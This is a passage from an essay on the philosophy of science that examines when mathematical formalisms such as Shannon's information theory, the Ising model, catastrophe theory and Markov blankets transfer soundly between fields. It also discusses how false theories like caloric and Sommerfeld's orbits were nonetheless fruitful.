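Luce's explanation fits the work of the 1950s better than it fits the theory as a whole. In 1959 Shannon published an extension that weights each kind of error separately, so that mistaking a tone for its neighbour can count for less than mistaking it for a distant one. In 2018 Noga Zaslavsky and her colleagues applied a related method to the colour words of more than a hundred languages, and found that most of the languages come close to the best possible compromise between simplicity and accuracy. *Whatever Happened to Information Theory in Psychology?*, a 2024 talk at the UC Irvine School of Social Sciences, returned to Luce's argument.

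The psychology of the 1950s also led to some of the successes in biology. Attneave (1954), in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, hoped that information theory would help psychologists describe more precisely what people see. Atick cites the paper as an early source of the idea, which Laughlin's experiment supports, that the senses recode signals efficiently. *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* (2025) describes Horace Barlow's version of the idea as a powerful framework for research on the senses.

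### "Information" in genes

Geneticists talk about codes, messages and transcription, but these words do not necessarily refer to information in Shannon's sense. DNA has four bases, so each can carry up to 2 bits, and the three billion bases of a human genome can carry about six billion. A random sequence of the same length has at least as much entropy but would not produce an organism, so entropy does not measure biological function.

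Ideas about codes did lead to one elegant but mistaken theory of how genes specify proteins. Cells read bases in threes, which gives 64 possible triplets for only 20 amino acids. In 1957 Francis Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel supposed that the code must prevent a cell from starting to read in the wrong place. This rules out the four triplets that repeat one base, such as AAA. The other 60 form 20 groups whose members are rotations of each other, like ACG, CGA and GAC. A code can use only one triplet from each group, so the maximum is 20, the same as the number of amino acids. But in 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei showed that UUU, one of the forbidden triplets, codes for an amino acid.

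Philosophers and biologists have since argued about whether genes contain information in some special sense. Critics such as Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray point out that, by Shannon's measure, the environment can carry information about an organism just as genes do. In many turtles, nest temperature determines sex, so it carries nearly one bit about whether a hatchling is male, while the genes carry almost none. In 2000 Maynard Smith replied that genes are special because natural selection has shaped them to produce particular results. He may be right, but his claim is about evolutionary function and uses none of Shannon's mathematics, so Shannon's theory cannot settle it and the claim is not evidence of the theory's fruitfulness.

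Shannon's theory is better suited to narrower questions, such as how much information it takes to locate a molecule's binding sites, which Thomas Schneider and his colleagues studied in 1986. The bacterium *E. coli* has roughly one site where a ribosome can begin work for every 1,550 positions, so locating these sites takes log₂ 1,550, or about 10.6 bits. The researchers measured how much the sequences at these sites have in common and got about 11 bits. The two amounts do not always match, since certain sites in a virus had about twice the information needed.

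### What the successful uses added

None of these successes depends on the noisy-channel theorem. Kelly, Laughlin, Dubuis and Schneider each gave another reason why the number of bits mattered in their own problem, and either proved the connection or checked it by measurement. Psychologists who looked for the mind's channel capacity borrowed a quantity that depends on long codes, but found nothing to replace those codes. Success and failure do not divide by field, however, since Miller tested his hypothesis properly in psychology and much of the talk about information in genes involves no measurement.

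People probably keep finding new uses for Shannon's formula because it contains a logarithm. The probabilities of independent events multiply, as do the returns of a gambler who reinvests, and a logarithm turns both products into sums that one can average. The formula is therefore useful in many problems where quantities multiply, although Boltzmann and Gibbs had found it useful long before anyone applied it to telephones.

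## How to tell transferred structure from borrowed words

In hindsight, it is easy to see who used the mathematics of Shannon's information theory and who used only its vocabulary. Someone judging a new application needs to know what to check without the benefit of hindsight. Structural transfer is reuse in which a formalism's definitions, assumptions and theorems hold in the new field and help produce results there. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several accounts of what makes a transfer sound, and each suggests a different check.

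### Matching the parts

In a 1966 book, the philosopher Mary Hesse divided the features of two analogous things into three groups. The positive analogy consists of features they are known to share, the negative analogy of known differences, and the neutral analogy of features that nobody has compared yet. People often think of electric current as flowing water, as Gentner notes in *Analogy* (2025). Differences in pressure drive water as differences in voltage drive current, which is part of the positive analogy. Water pours out of a cut pipe but current stops at a cut wire, which is part of the negative analogy.

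People hope to learn something from the neutral analogy, but it can also mislead them. Doubling the diameter of a wire lets four times as much current through, while doubling the diameter of a pipe lets sixteen times as much water through in smooth flow. Someone who relied on the analogy might expect only four times as much water.

Hesse also wanted the features within each field to be connected in comparable ways, for instance by cause and effect. The American psychologist Dedre Gentner made such connections the core of her 1983 theory of structure mapping. In this theory, a good analogy preserves relations, preferably a whole system of causal or mathematical ones, so when electricity is compared to water, it does not matter that only water is wet.

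But people do not usually think of analogies by their shared structure. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, had people read some stories and later asked which of them new stories brought to mind. In one original, a hunter misses a hawk because his arrows have no feathers. The hawk gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. One new story had the same plot but concerned two countries, missiles and computers. Another concerned an eagle and a hunter but had a different plot. Stories with similar characters reminded people of the originals more often, although people judged the ones with the same plot to be sounder matches. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving inert knowledge*, add that people do sometimes recall a shared structure without help.

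Words like "code" and "noise" are surface features too, so a biologist who thinks of Shannon because of them still has to compare the two subjects part by part.

Even a careful comparison depends on how one describes the subjects. An ecologist can treat a forest as a network of trees, species or nutrient flows, and each description has a different structure. According to Knuuttila and Loettgers, in *Magnetized Memories*, the philosopher Paul Bartha therefore also asks anyone drawing an analogy to state which connection in the old field matters and to have good grounds to expect it in the new one.

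### Templates

The philosopher Paul Humphreys thinks that scientists can often do without analogy. He points out that scientists in many unrelated fields reuse a small number of "computational templates", which are equations and methods that people can actually calculate with. To reuse a template, they only have to check whether its assumptions hold.

One of his examples is the Poisson distribution, which Siméon Denis Poisson published in 1837 in a book about court verdicts. If events happen independently at a constant average rate of λ per year, the chance of a year with none is e^(−λ). In 1898 the statistician Ladislaus Bortkiewicz applied the distribution to Prussian cavalrymen killed by horse kicks. His 200 yearly records, each for one army corps, contained 122 deaths, an average of 0.61 per record. The formula predicts 200 × e^(−0.61), or about 109, records with no deaths, and there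 were 109. Bortkiewicz needed the deaths to be independent, but he did not need cavalrymen to resemble jurors. The deaths would not have been independent if one panicking horse had often killed several men.

Knuuttila and Loettgers reply that this does not explain why a scientist tries one template and not another. They prefer the term "model templates", which combine the mathematics with a general idea about how some kinds of system behave. In 1967, for example, the economist Richard Goodwin adapted equations for predators and prey to the conflict between workers and capitalists. The idea of two groups that depend on and harm each other made the equations seem worth trying. Humphreys answers that one can derive Goodwin's equations from explicit economic assumptions. Both sides can be right, because the general idea helps people find a template and the assumptions justify using it.

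### From magnets to memories

In the 1920s the German physicist Ernst Ising studied a model that treats iron as a grid of tiny magnets, called spins. Each spin S points up (+1) or down (−1), and a number Jᵢⱼ gives the strength of the interaction between spins i and j. The energy is

E = −½ Σ Jᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ,

summed over all pairs of different spins, with each pair counted twice. If J is positive for neighbouring spins, the energy is lowest when they all agree, and the iron is then magnetic. In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick studied a version for disordered magnets, in which some pairs tend to agree and others to disagree. No arrangement suits every pair, so there are many arrangements whose energy any small change would increase.

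The American physicist John Hopfield wanted to know how a brain can recover a whole memory, such as a friend's face, from part of it. In 1982 he proposed that each memory could be a low-energy arrangement of a network of neurons. He imagined a landscape in which each memory is a valley, an incomplete memory is a point on a slope, and remembering is like water running down.

| In the magnet | In Hopfield's network | How well it carries over |
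|---|---|---|
| Spin, up or down | Neuron, active or inactive | Well, as a simplification |
| Interaction between two spins | Connection between two neurons | Same place in the equations, but learning sets its strength |
| Magnetic field acting on a spin | Total input to a neuron | Same formula |
| Energy | A number calculated from the network's state | Same formula, but not physical energy |
| Low-energy arrangement | Stored memory | Well, once a learning rule puts it there |
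| Temperature | Randomness in how neurons respond | In artificial networks, where a programmer can set it |

The valleys in a disordered magnet are random, so Hopfield needed a way to put them in the right places. He adapted a rule from the psychologist Donald Hebb. For every stored pattern, the rule adds 1 to the connection between two neurons that are in the same state and subtracts 1 if they are in different states. (This is the version for neurons with values of +1 and −1.)

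Suppose five neurons store the single pattern + + − − +, and the network starts with the last one wrong. The other four all push it towards +, so its total input is 4 and it changes to +, lowering the energy from −2 to −10. In general, when a neuron changes to match the sign of its total input h, the energy falls by 2|h|. If the network updates one neuron at a time, every change lowers the energy, and because there are only finitely many states, the network must eventually stop changing.

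The proof that energy falls whenever a neuron changes state requires the connection from i to j to be as strong as the one from j to i, which is not generally true in brains. If neuron A copies neuron B, and B does the opposite of A, the pair cycles through ++, +−, −− and −+ forever, and no quantity can fall at every step of a cycle. *Memory and Attractor Dynamics*, a chapter of the textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, explains that the energy picture fails for asymmetric networks, although they can still settle into stored memories.

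The physics of magnets also gave results about memory. Hopfield's simulations suggested that a network of N neurons could store about 0.15N random patterns before it made serious errors. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky used methods developed for disordered magnets to calculate a limit of about 0.138N, or 138 patterns for 1,000 neurons.

The transfer therefore works very well for artificial networks. Hopfield's model is mathematically both a spin system and an associative memory, as Mourão (2026) describes it in *The Statistical Mechanics of Associative Memories*. As a theory of the brain, the model is only a hypothesis. In the classic version, for instance, a cue sets the starting state and then has no further effect. Fernandez, writing for the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports that some researchers think the model leaves out much of how new information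 guides recall.

### Catastrophe theory

The French mathematician René Thom studied how gradual causes can have sudden effects. His theorem concerns systems that settle at a minimum of a smooth function, called a potential, as a ball settles in a dip. Gradual changes in a few controls can make the dip disappear, and the ball then rolls into another. Thom found that with at most four controls, dips typically appear and disappear in only seven basic ways.

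One of these is the cusp, which has two controls, a and b. Its standard potential is

V = x⁴/4 − ax²/2 − bx.

When a is 3, there are two dips while b is between −2 and 2. If b rises slowly from a low value, the system stays in the left-hand dip until b reaches 2, then jumps from x = −1 to x = 2. If b then falls, the system does not jump back until b reaches −2.

In the 1970s the British mathematician Christopher Zeeman used the cusp to explain why a dog that is both angry and frightened may suddenly switch between retreat and attack. He had a rough way to measure the two controls, rage and fear, because Konrad Lorenz had reported that a dog shows rage by opening its mouth and fear by flattening its ears. With Carlos Isnard, Zeeman proposed a similar model of how a nation decides to go to war.

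Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked such models in *Nature* in 1977. The theorem was sound, but the people who applied it had not shown that its assumptions held. Nobody had found a potential that governs a dog's behaviour, and some systems, such as the two neurons that cycle forever, have none. The theorem also applies only to a small region around the point where the dips merge, and the user can stretch and bend the axes. It is therefore little guide to how a real dog behaves over the full range of fear and rage.

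*A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Sussmann and Zahler, 1978) uses the war model to argue that the catastrophes in many such models are "only a restatement of the fact that discontinuities exist". This is a little too harsh for the dog model, because its cusp also predicts that the dog will start and stop attacking at different points. But a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 behaves in the same way, so confirming the prediction would not show that anyone needed Thom's theorem.

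Defenders replied that the critics were rejecting good applications along with bad ones. The best applications were in optics, where the assumption follows from known physics, because light takes paths whose travel time does not change, to a first approximation, when the path varies slightly. Michael Berry and others used the theory to analyse the bright curves where rays focus, like the one at the bottom of a sunlit coffee cup. They could predict, for instance, that the peak brightness at the point of a cusp varies as one over the square root of the wavelength.

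Some social scientists also tried to make the cusp testable. From the late 1970s, Loren Cobb developed statistical methods for fitting a cusp to data. In 2009, Raoul Grasman and two colleagues published software that compares the cusp with a steep S-shaped curve, which changes quickly but never jumps, so that data can count against the cusp.

### Markov blankets

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 to simplify probability calculations. In a network where arrows show which variables directly influence which, a variable's blanket is the smallest set of variables whose values make all the others irrelevant to estimating it. The blanket consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

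*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a burglar alarm that responds to movement and sometimes to a power surge. A neighbour, John, phones if he hears the alarm, but his tinnitus sometimes makes him phone when the alarm is silent. To estimate whether he will phone, we need to know only about the alarm and the tinnitus. The Markov blanket of "movement" includes the power surge because, if the alarm sounds, a surge would explain it and make movement less likely.

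The British neuroscientist Karl Friston put Markov blankets to a new use. His free energy principle is roughly that living things act to keep what they sense close to what they expect. In 2013 he simulated a "primordial soup" of interacting particles, took the eight most closely connected states as the inside of an organism and calculated their blanket. The particles in the blanket surrounded the inner ones like a cell membrane. Other researchers then used blankets to say where organisms, minds and even societies end.

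Bruineberg and colleagues call these boundaries "Friston blankets" to distinguish them from Pearl's. They argue that the boundary in the simulation depends on choices that the mathematics does not dictate. Friston counted electrochemical forces but not the other forces between the particles, and he could have chosen more or fewer than eight states. The blanket's position around the inside is also unsurprising, because the particles affect only their near neighbours.

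Their example of the knee-jerk reflex is more damaging. The patient's motor command and a doctor's hammer can both activate the spinal neurons that move the leg. The hammer belongs to the command's blanket because the blanket includes other causes of the command's effects. If the blanket is the patient's boundary, then that boundary includes the doctor's hammer.

Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, answers that both kinds of blanket are the same mathematical object in different settings. He compares them to the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which have nothing between them as whole numbers but infinitely many numbers between them as real numbers. The comparison also supports his critics' case, because theorems about whole numbers can fail for real numbers, so anyone who moves a concept into a new setting has to check its theorems again. In 2021 Martin Biehl and two colleagues criticised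 inconsistencies in how the literature treated blankets, and Friston and his colleagues responded with more detailed conditions.

Ramstead also says that the theory only offers useful models of boundaries, but in 2019 he and others called their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "ontological", meaning claims about what exists. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz think there are intermediate positions between these two readings (*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, 2022).

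In a commentary published with the article by Bruineberg and colleagues, the philosopher Mark Sprevak makes the best case for Friston blankets. He points out that a person's average coffee consumption also depends on choices about how to measure it, and nobody concludes that it is unreal. Cells, people and nations overlap, so we have to say which kind of agent we mean before looking for its boundary. This is right, but a biologist who makes those choices has already drawn much of the boundary.

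### Five questions

The following test comes from comparing these three cases and is not an established one in philosophy.

| Question | Magnets and artificial memory networks | The cusp and Zeeman's dog | Markov blankets as boundaries of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the objects mapped? | Yes, one by one | Partly: rage and fear have rough measures, the potential has none | Only after the modeller chooses the variables |
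| Do the assumptions hold? | Yes, if connections are symmetric | Nobody has shown that they do | Under extra conditions, which real organisms may not meet |
| Does a theorem do work? | Yes: the energy argument explains why the network settles | Very little | The definition picks out a set of variables, but no theorem makes it a boundary |
| Could the application have failed? | Yes: simulations could have contradicted the calculated capacity | Hardly, without measurements of behaviour | Hardly: even a steam engine's governor can count as minimising free energy |
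| Would the field's own tools have done as well? | Not for calculating capacity | Probably | Often, since biologists can already find a cell membrane |

The questions apply to each use of a concept separately, so the cusp can do badly on them when applied to dogs and well when applied to light. The theorem also does not have to come from the original formalism. Kelly proved a new theorem about gambling to establish what the coding theorem could not.

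Failing a test does not mean that an application only borrowed vocabulary. The idea that memory has a fixed capacity in bits, for example, failed when Miller tested it. The wasp tests of Hamilton's sex ratios were equally risky and succeeded.

A borrowed formalism deserves less credit if the field's own tools would have done as well. Shun'ichi Amari analysed a similar memory network in 1972 without starting from magnets, so people could have had the network without Ising's model, but they would have had more trouble working out how much it could store. Kolmogorov complexity deserves less credit for the Shellsort bound, because a counting argument later replaced it in the proof, but the original proof still transferred structure.

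## Theories that were fruitful and false

McMullin's argument from fertility to truth works only if false theories are usually less fertile than true ones. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), the American philosopher Larry Laudan attacked the general link between success and truth. He listed a dozen theories that had explained or predicted a good deal even though their central objects do not exist, such as the crystalline spheres that carried the planets and the four humours of medicine. He also pointed to roughly correct theories that had been unsuccessful, such as Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents, which had little success for decades.

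Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory whose objects we still believe in, we could find six whose objects we don't. He did not count them, and many theories on his list had few precise successes. Even a ratio of six to one would not show that success is worthless as evidence of truth. If scientists have proposed a hundred false theories for every true one, the odds of truth rise about seventeenfold among the successful theories, from 1 to 100 to 1 to 6. The list does refute the claim that success guarantees truth. It is more useful to look closely at a few false theories with precise successes and ask where those successes came from.

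### The heat fluid

Around 1800 many physicists thought heat was caloric, a weightless fluid that could not be created or destroyed and whose particles repelled each other. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used this theory to correct Newton's value for the speed of sound.

Sound is a wave of compression, so it travels faster in air that resists compression more strongly. Newton assumed in effect that the air's temperature stays the same, which gives a speed of √(P/ρ), where P is the pressure and ρ the density. At 0°C this is about 280 metres per second, but the real speed is about 331. (Newton put the difference down to the size of the air's particles and to vapours in the air.) Laplace realised that compression warms the air, and that in a sound wave this happens too quickly for the heat to escape. If the volume shrinks by 1%, the pressure rises by 1% at constant temperature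 but by about 1.4% if no heat escapes. The correct formula is therefore

v = √(γP/ρ),

where γ, about 1.4, is the heat needed to warm air by one degree at constant pressure, divided by the heat needed at constant volume. This gives 331 metres per second. Laplace had only rough measurements of γ to work with, but by the early 1820s his formula agreed with the measured speed to within about 1%.

Laplace explained the warming by saying that compression squeezes out caloric hidden between the particles. The derivation needs only the measured value of γ and the premise that no heat enters or leaves during each compression, both of which modern physicists accept. Caloric may have helped Laplace think of the correction, but he could have reached the number without it.

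The French engineer Sadi Carnot depended on caloric more heavily. In 1824 he compared a steam engine to a water mill, with caloric falling from the hot boiler to the cold condenser and doing work on the way without being used up. He then imagined an ideal engine that could run in reverse, using work to lift caloric back to the boiler. If another engine could get more work from the same fall of caloric, it could drive the ideal engine backwards, return all the caloric to the boiler and still have work left over. That would be perpetual motion, so no engine can get more work from that fall than the ideal one. The most work a given amount of heat can do therefore depends only on the two temperatures, whatever substance the engine uses. Carnot tested this by calculating, from the available data, the work done by 1,000 units of heat falling by one degree at about 78°C. He got 1.212 units of work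 for steam and 1.230 for alcohol vapour.

The theorem is correct. In modern terms, the largest fraction of heat that an engine can turn into work is 1 − T₂/T₁, where T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of the boiler and condenser measured from absolute zero. At 450 and 300 kelvins, the limit is one third. An engine at that limit turns 100 of every 300 joules of heat into work and passes the other 200 to the condenser, whereas Carnot thought that all 300 reached the condenser.

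His proof depends on this mistake. Suppose a better engine turned 120 of the 300 joules into work. It could use 100 of those 120 joules to run the ideal engine backwards, which would take 200 joules from the condenser and return 300 to the boiler. The 20 joules of work left over would come from the condenser, which received 180 joules and gave up 200. Carnot would have said that they came from nothing, but energy would be conserved, so there would be no contradiction. Around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) repaired the proof by adding a new principle. In Thomson's version, no engine can do work simply by cooling a single body.

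A defender of Carnot can point out that heat divided by temperature does pass through the ideal engine unchanged. It is 300/450 at the boiler and 200/300 at the condenser, both equal to 2/3. Clausius later named this quantity entropy. In this respect Carnot's caloric behaves more like entropy than like heat, although the concept of entropy did not yet exist in 1824.

Other theories on Laudan's list show the same pattern. Chemists once held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and that a metal loses it when it turns to powder (calx). Joseph Priestley thought that hydrogen was phlogiston, so he expected it to turn lead calx back into lead, and in the early 1780s he found that it did. This works because hydrogen removes oxygen from the calx. Fresnel used assumptions about a vibrating ether to work out how much light glass reflects, about 4% for a ray that strikes ordinary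 glass head-on. Physicists have given up the ether but still use his equations, because James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism leads to the same ones. Realists find the ether a much easier case than phlogiston because Fresnel's equations have survived intact, while Priestley's success depended on a regular connection between burning and its reversal.

### Sommerfeld's orbits

In Bohr's 1913 model, hydrogen's single electron circles the nucleus like a planet, but only in certain orbits. The atom gives off light when the electron jumps to a lower orbit. The orbits have energies of −13.6/n² electronvolts, where n is 1, 2, 3 and so on. These energies account for the main lines in hydrogen's spectrum, but Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had found in 1887 that one of those lines is two lines very close together. Such small splittings are called fine structure.

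Arnold Sommerfeld, a German physicist, explained it in 1916 by adding ellipses and relativity to the model. He described each orbit by two whole numbers. One, k, fixes the electron's angular momentum and starts at 1. The other, n_r, fixes its motion towards and away from the nucleus and starts at 0. Their sum is Bohr's n. Without relativity, every orbit with the same n has the same energy. But an electron on an ellipse speeds up near the nucleus, and relativity then makes it harder to accelerate, so the whole ellipse slowly turns. The derivation in Barley, Ruffing and Suslov (2025), in *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective*, implies a turn of about a hundredth of a degree per orbit when k is 1. The energy, not counting the electron's rest energy, becomes

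E = mc² / √(1 + [Zα / (n_r + √(k² − Z²α²))]²) − mc².

Here m is the electron's mass, c the speed of light, Z the charge of the nucleus (1 for hydrogen) and α a constant of about 1/137. To a close approximation,

E ≈ −13.6 × (Z²/n²) × [1 + (Z²α²/n²)(n/k − 3/4)] electronvolts.

For hydrogen with n = 2, the term n/k − 3/4 is 1.25 when k is 1 and 0.25 when k is 2. The two energies therefore differ by only about one part in 75,000. The gap is 16 times as wide in ionised helium, which also has one electron but twice the nuclear charge. Friedrich Paschen measured the helium lines and told Sommerfeld on 21 May 1916 that they confirmed his predictions, according to *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style*. *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?* (Vickers, 2012) quotes Paschen as writing that his results "agree everywhere most beautifully with your fine structures". Max Planck compared the achievement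 to the prediction of Neptune.

Sommerfeld knew about the double line and chose his orbits partly to allow for it, so the existence of a splitting gives his theory little support. The size of the splitting is much better evidence, because he could not adjust any quantity to get it right. But the agreement was less perfect than textbooks suggest. The formula gives the energies but not which jumps the electron will make or how bright the lines will be. Physicists tried at least six sets of rules for this between 1916 and 1926, and none fitted all the data.

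In 1928 the British physicist Paul Dirac published a relativistic version of quantum mechanics. Charles Darwin (a grandson of the naturalist) and Walter Gordon solved his equation for hydrogen and obtained exactly Sommerfeld's formula. But Dirac's electron has no definite orbit, and it has spin, a built-in angular momentum that Sommerfeld had left out. Most textbooks attribute the fine structure to the interaction between the electron's spin and its motion.

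### Luck or shared structure

Realists generally hold that a new theory should explain why the old one succeeded, a thesis that Laudan also attacked. Many physicists have attributed the old theory's success in this case to luck. Ralph Kronig called it "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics".

Keppeler's *Torus quantization for spinning particles* shows how two mistakes in Sommerfeld's theory could cancel. Keppeler uses an approximation that keeps the electron's path but adds corrections for waves and spin. The wave correction adds ½ to each of Sommerfeld's whole numbers, and spin then adds or subtracts another ½, which makes them whole numbers again. Keppeler calls this "a freak of nature". Both corrections are large compared with the fine structure itself. Schrödinger's first relativistic wave equation, which left out spin, in effect replaces the k values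 1 and 2 with ½ and 1½ when n is 2. The term n/k then differs by 8/3 instead of 1, so the predicted gap between the two energy levels is more than two and a half times too wide.

Werner Heisenberg suspected that Sommerfeld's and Dirac's theories might share a mathematical symmetry that leads to the same formula. In 1983 Lawrence Biedenharn found a close correspondence between the two derivations. Sommerfeld had simplified his problem by using axes that turn with the ellipse, so that the ellipse seems to stand still. Biedenharn found a step in Dirac's derivation that removes spin from the equation in much the same way.

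In 2012 Vickers thought realists almost certainly could not explain Sommerfeld's success, but his later paper *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism* uses Biedenharn's work to argue that they can. He says the turning of the orbit plays the same role in Sommerfeld's theory as spin does in Dirac's, and that each follows from making the mechanics relativistic. He also objects to the idea that two mistakes cancelled out, because nobody can remove spin from Dirac's theory to see what difference it makes.

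The last objection is not very convincing, since Schrödinger's relativistic wave equation, which omits spin, gives the wrong energies. But cancellation is compatible with shared structure, since a symmetry may make the two corrections cancel exactly. Vickers's best point is that several sets of assumptions lead to the same energies. This makes it less surprising that a false theory predicted them, and makes the success weaker evidence for any one set, including Sommerfeld's orbits.

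### Parts that survive

Realists now usually claim only that the parts of a theory that produced its successes are probably at least nearly true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* discusses whether some parts of theories are more likely to survive than others, and the realist reply requires that the successful parts are. This reply works well for the speed of sound. It also works fairly well for Bohr, because stable energy levels can explain most of what he used orbits to explain. It works badly for Carnot, who needed the false assumption that caloric is conserved to complete his proof. Vickers points out that if a prediction needs five assumptions and one is radically false, the truth of the other four does not explain why the prediction succeeded.

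The philosopher Kyle Stanford objects that realists identify the successful parts with hindsight. If they use today's theories to decide which parts of the old ones mattered, they will naturally find that those parts have survived. Their method would also have been little use to scientists when the old theories were current. Stanford thinks that nineteenth-century scientists would have found the idea of light waves without an ether to travel in unintelligible. Similarly, most physicists in 1916 thought of Sommerfeld's orbits as the theory itself, not as an optional addition to a formula.

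Vickers answers that he is describing what people should have believed, not what they did believe. A physicist in 1916 should have become somewhat more confident in the orbits, but much more confident in the mathematics that led directly to the predictions. Scientists can also apply this advice without hindsight, by replacing an assumption and checking whether the prediction changes. For instance, adding ½ to Sommerfeld's whole numbers doesn't change the energies in the version of his theory without relativity, because one can relabel the levels. Physicists in 1915 could have noticed this and stayed neutral about the ½. But somebody has to think of the replacement, and it took about 26 years for anyone to find a principle that could replace the conservation of caloric in Carnot's proof.

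### McMullin's favourite example

McMullin's favourite example of de-idealisation was the development of Bohr's model. He thought the model itself had suggested the complications that later physicists added back. In *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style*, Schindler goes through the history step by step and concludes that it does not support this account.

Schindler gives a reason to doubt that the step to ellipses put back a complication, even though planets move in ellipses. Bohr's electrons already broke the ordinary laws of physics, under which a circling charge should radiate away its energy and fall into the nucleus, so physicists could not assume that those laws required ellipses. Bohr and Sommerfeld both said that they were trying to account for the observed spectra, and neither described ellipses as a return to realism. Sommerfeld also kept circular orbits and considered them the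 most likely kind, but this point is weak because allowing ellipses does not mean forbidding circles. Spin fits McMullin's account worst of all. George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit introduced it in 1925 to explain how magnetic fields split certain spectral lines, and McMullin admitted that nothing in the original model suggested it.

Bohr's treatment of the nucleus supports McMullin's view better. Bohr first treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy, which implied that certain numbers for ionised helium should be exactly 4 times those for hydrogen. The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was about 4.0016. Bohr then allowed the nucleus to move slightly, as any nucleus of finite mass must, and calculated a ratio of 4.00163. Schindler concentrates on the change from hydrogen to helium and says little about this correction, but it is just the sort of improvement McMullin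 had in mind.

Schindler accepts that Bohr's model was fertile and that physicists found the changes to it natural. He contrasts it with the kinetic theory of gases, which had trouble explaining γ, the same ratio that Laplace needed for the speed of sound. The theory predicts that γ = (f + 2)/f, where f is the number of independent ways a molecule can hold energy. Molecules of two atoms can move in three directions and rotate in two ways, so f = 5 and γ = 7/5, or 1.4, which is close to the measured value. But physicists believed that the molecules also vibrate, and counting vibration makes f = 6 and γ only 1.33. In 1876 Boltzmann left the vibration out. Maxwell and others found this implausible, because the light that gases emit seemed to show that their molecules vibrate.

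Quantum mechanics later showed that Boltzmann was nearly right, since these vibrations matter only at high temperatures. Physicists had distrusted his change, yet they welcomed changes to Bohr's model that added detail to orbits that do not exist. How natural a modification seems to a researcher is evidently a poor guide to whether the theory is true.

### Fruitful for other reasons

Formalisms such as Shannon's cannot be false in the way caloric theory was. But their makers usually have a reason for thinking the definitions matter, and that reason can be wrong even if the formalism is very fruitful.

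In 1854 the English mathematician George Boole published an algebra of logic in *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought*. In this algebra, x can stand for choosing the red things from a group. Choosing them twice gives the same result as choosing them once, so xx = x. The only ordinary numbers that obey this rule are 0 and 1. Boole believed that such rules described how the human mind reasons.

In his 1937 master's thesis, Shannon applied this algebra to electrical switches. A switch has two positions, and two switches that open and close together behave like a single switch when wired in series, so xx = x again. Since "x and (x or y)" is equivalent to x, an engineer can also use the algebra to simplify a circuit, replacing three switches with one. Shannon's use passes every test of a sound transfer, but it does not depend on Boole's view of the mind. Psychologists have since found many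 ways in which people's reasoning departs from Boole's rules.

It is easier to tell which parts of a formalism its results depend on than to do the same for a physical theory, because anyone can read the proofs and see which definitions they use. None of Boole's proofs needs a premise about human thought, so his readers could have separated the algebra from the psychology in 1854 without knowing what either would lead to. This separation also limits what an unplanned use can show. Shannon's circuits are good reason to trust Boole's algebra for things with two states, but anyone who wants to use it as a theory of reasoning still has to study how people reason.

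## How long unplanned uses take to appear

Boole's algebra had been in print for 83 years when Shannon used it to simplify circuits. Mathematicians often tell stories like this to defend research with no obvious use. Rowlett (2011) collected seven of them in *The Unplanned Impact of Mathematics* and warned that an application can take centuries to appear. The table gives the delay in six well-known cases. In the oldest case, Greek geometers studied conic sections, the curves made by slicing a cone, and Johannes Kepler later found that Mars moves along one of them, the ellipse.

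| Formalism | Stated | Later use | Delay in years | Source of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conic sections | About 200 BC | Planetary orbits, 1609 | About 1,800 | Apollonius's *Conics*; Kepler's book on Mars |
| Boole's logic | 1854 | Switching circuits, 1937 | 83 | Boole's *Laws of Thought*; Shannon's master's thesis |
| Riemann's geometry of curved spaces | 1854 | General relativity, from 1912 | 58 | Rowlett |
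| Nash equilibrium | 1950 | Evolutionarily stable strategy, 1973 | 23 | Nash's thesis; Maynard Smith and Price's article |
| Kolmogorov complexity | 1965 | Proofs about computation, about 1980 | 15 | Kolmogorov's article; the early incompressibility proofs |
| Shannon's information theory | 1948 | Gambling, 1956 | 8 | Shannon's and Kelly's articles |

Most of these figures depend on which use one counts. Kepler's use of conic sections was the most famous, but not the first outside pure geometry. Diocles, who lived at about the same time as Apollonius, had already shown that a parabolic mirror focuses sunlight to a point. The American philosopher Charles Peirce noticed in 1886 that electrical switches could carry out logical operations, which would cut Boole's delay to 32 years. Lewontin's unsuccessful attempt to bring game theory into evolution came 11 years after Nash's thesis. Bernhard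 Riemann foresaw that his geometry might describe physical space, so its use in general relativity was not entirely unplanned.

Some supposedly unplanned uses were intended but came late. In 1843 William Rowan Hamilton invented quaternions, a kind of four-part number, and he spent the rest of his life promoting them for geometry and mechanics. Physicists mostly preferred vectors. Programmers now use quaternions to rotate objects in computer games, an industry Hamilton didn't foresee, but the geometry is much the same as the geometry he promoted them for.

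### Two older theories and neural networks

Computational mechanics grew out of attempts in the 1970s and early 1980s to find the order behind turbulent fluids. In *The Origins of Computational Mechanics*, the physicist James Crutchfield (2017) says that its main goal is to define pattern and structure so that people can detect and measure the organisation of complex systems. The theory, which he set out in 1989, is based on treating two histories as the same if they lead to the same predictions.

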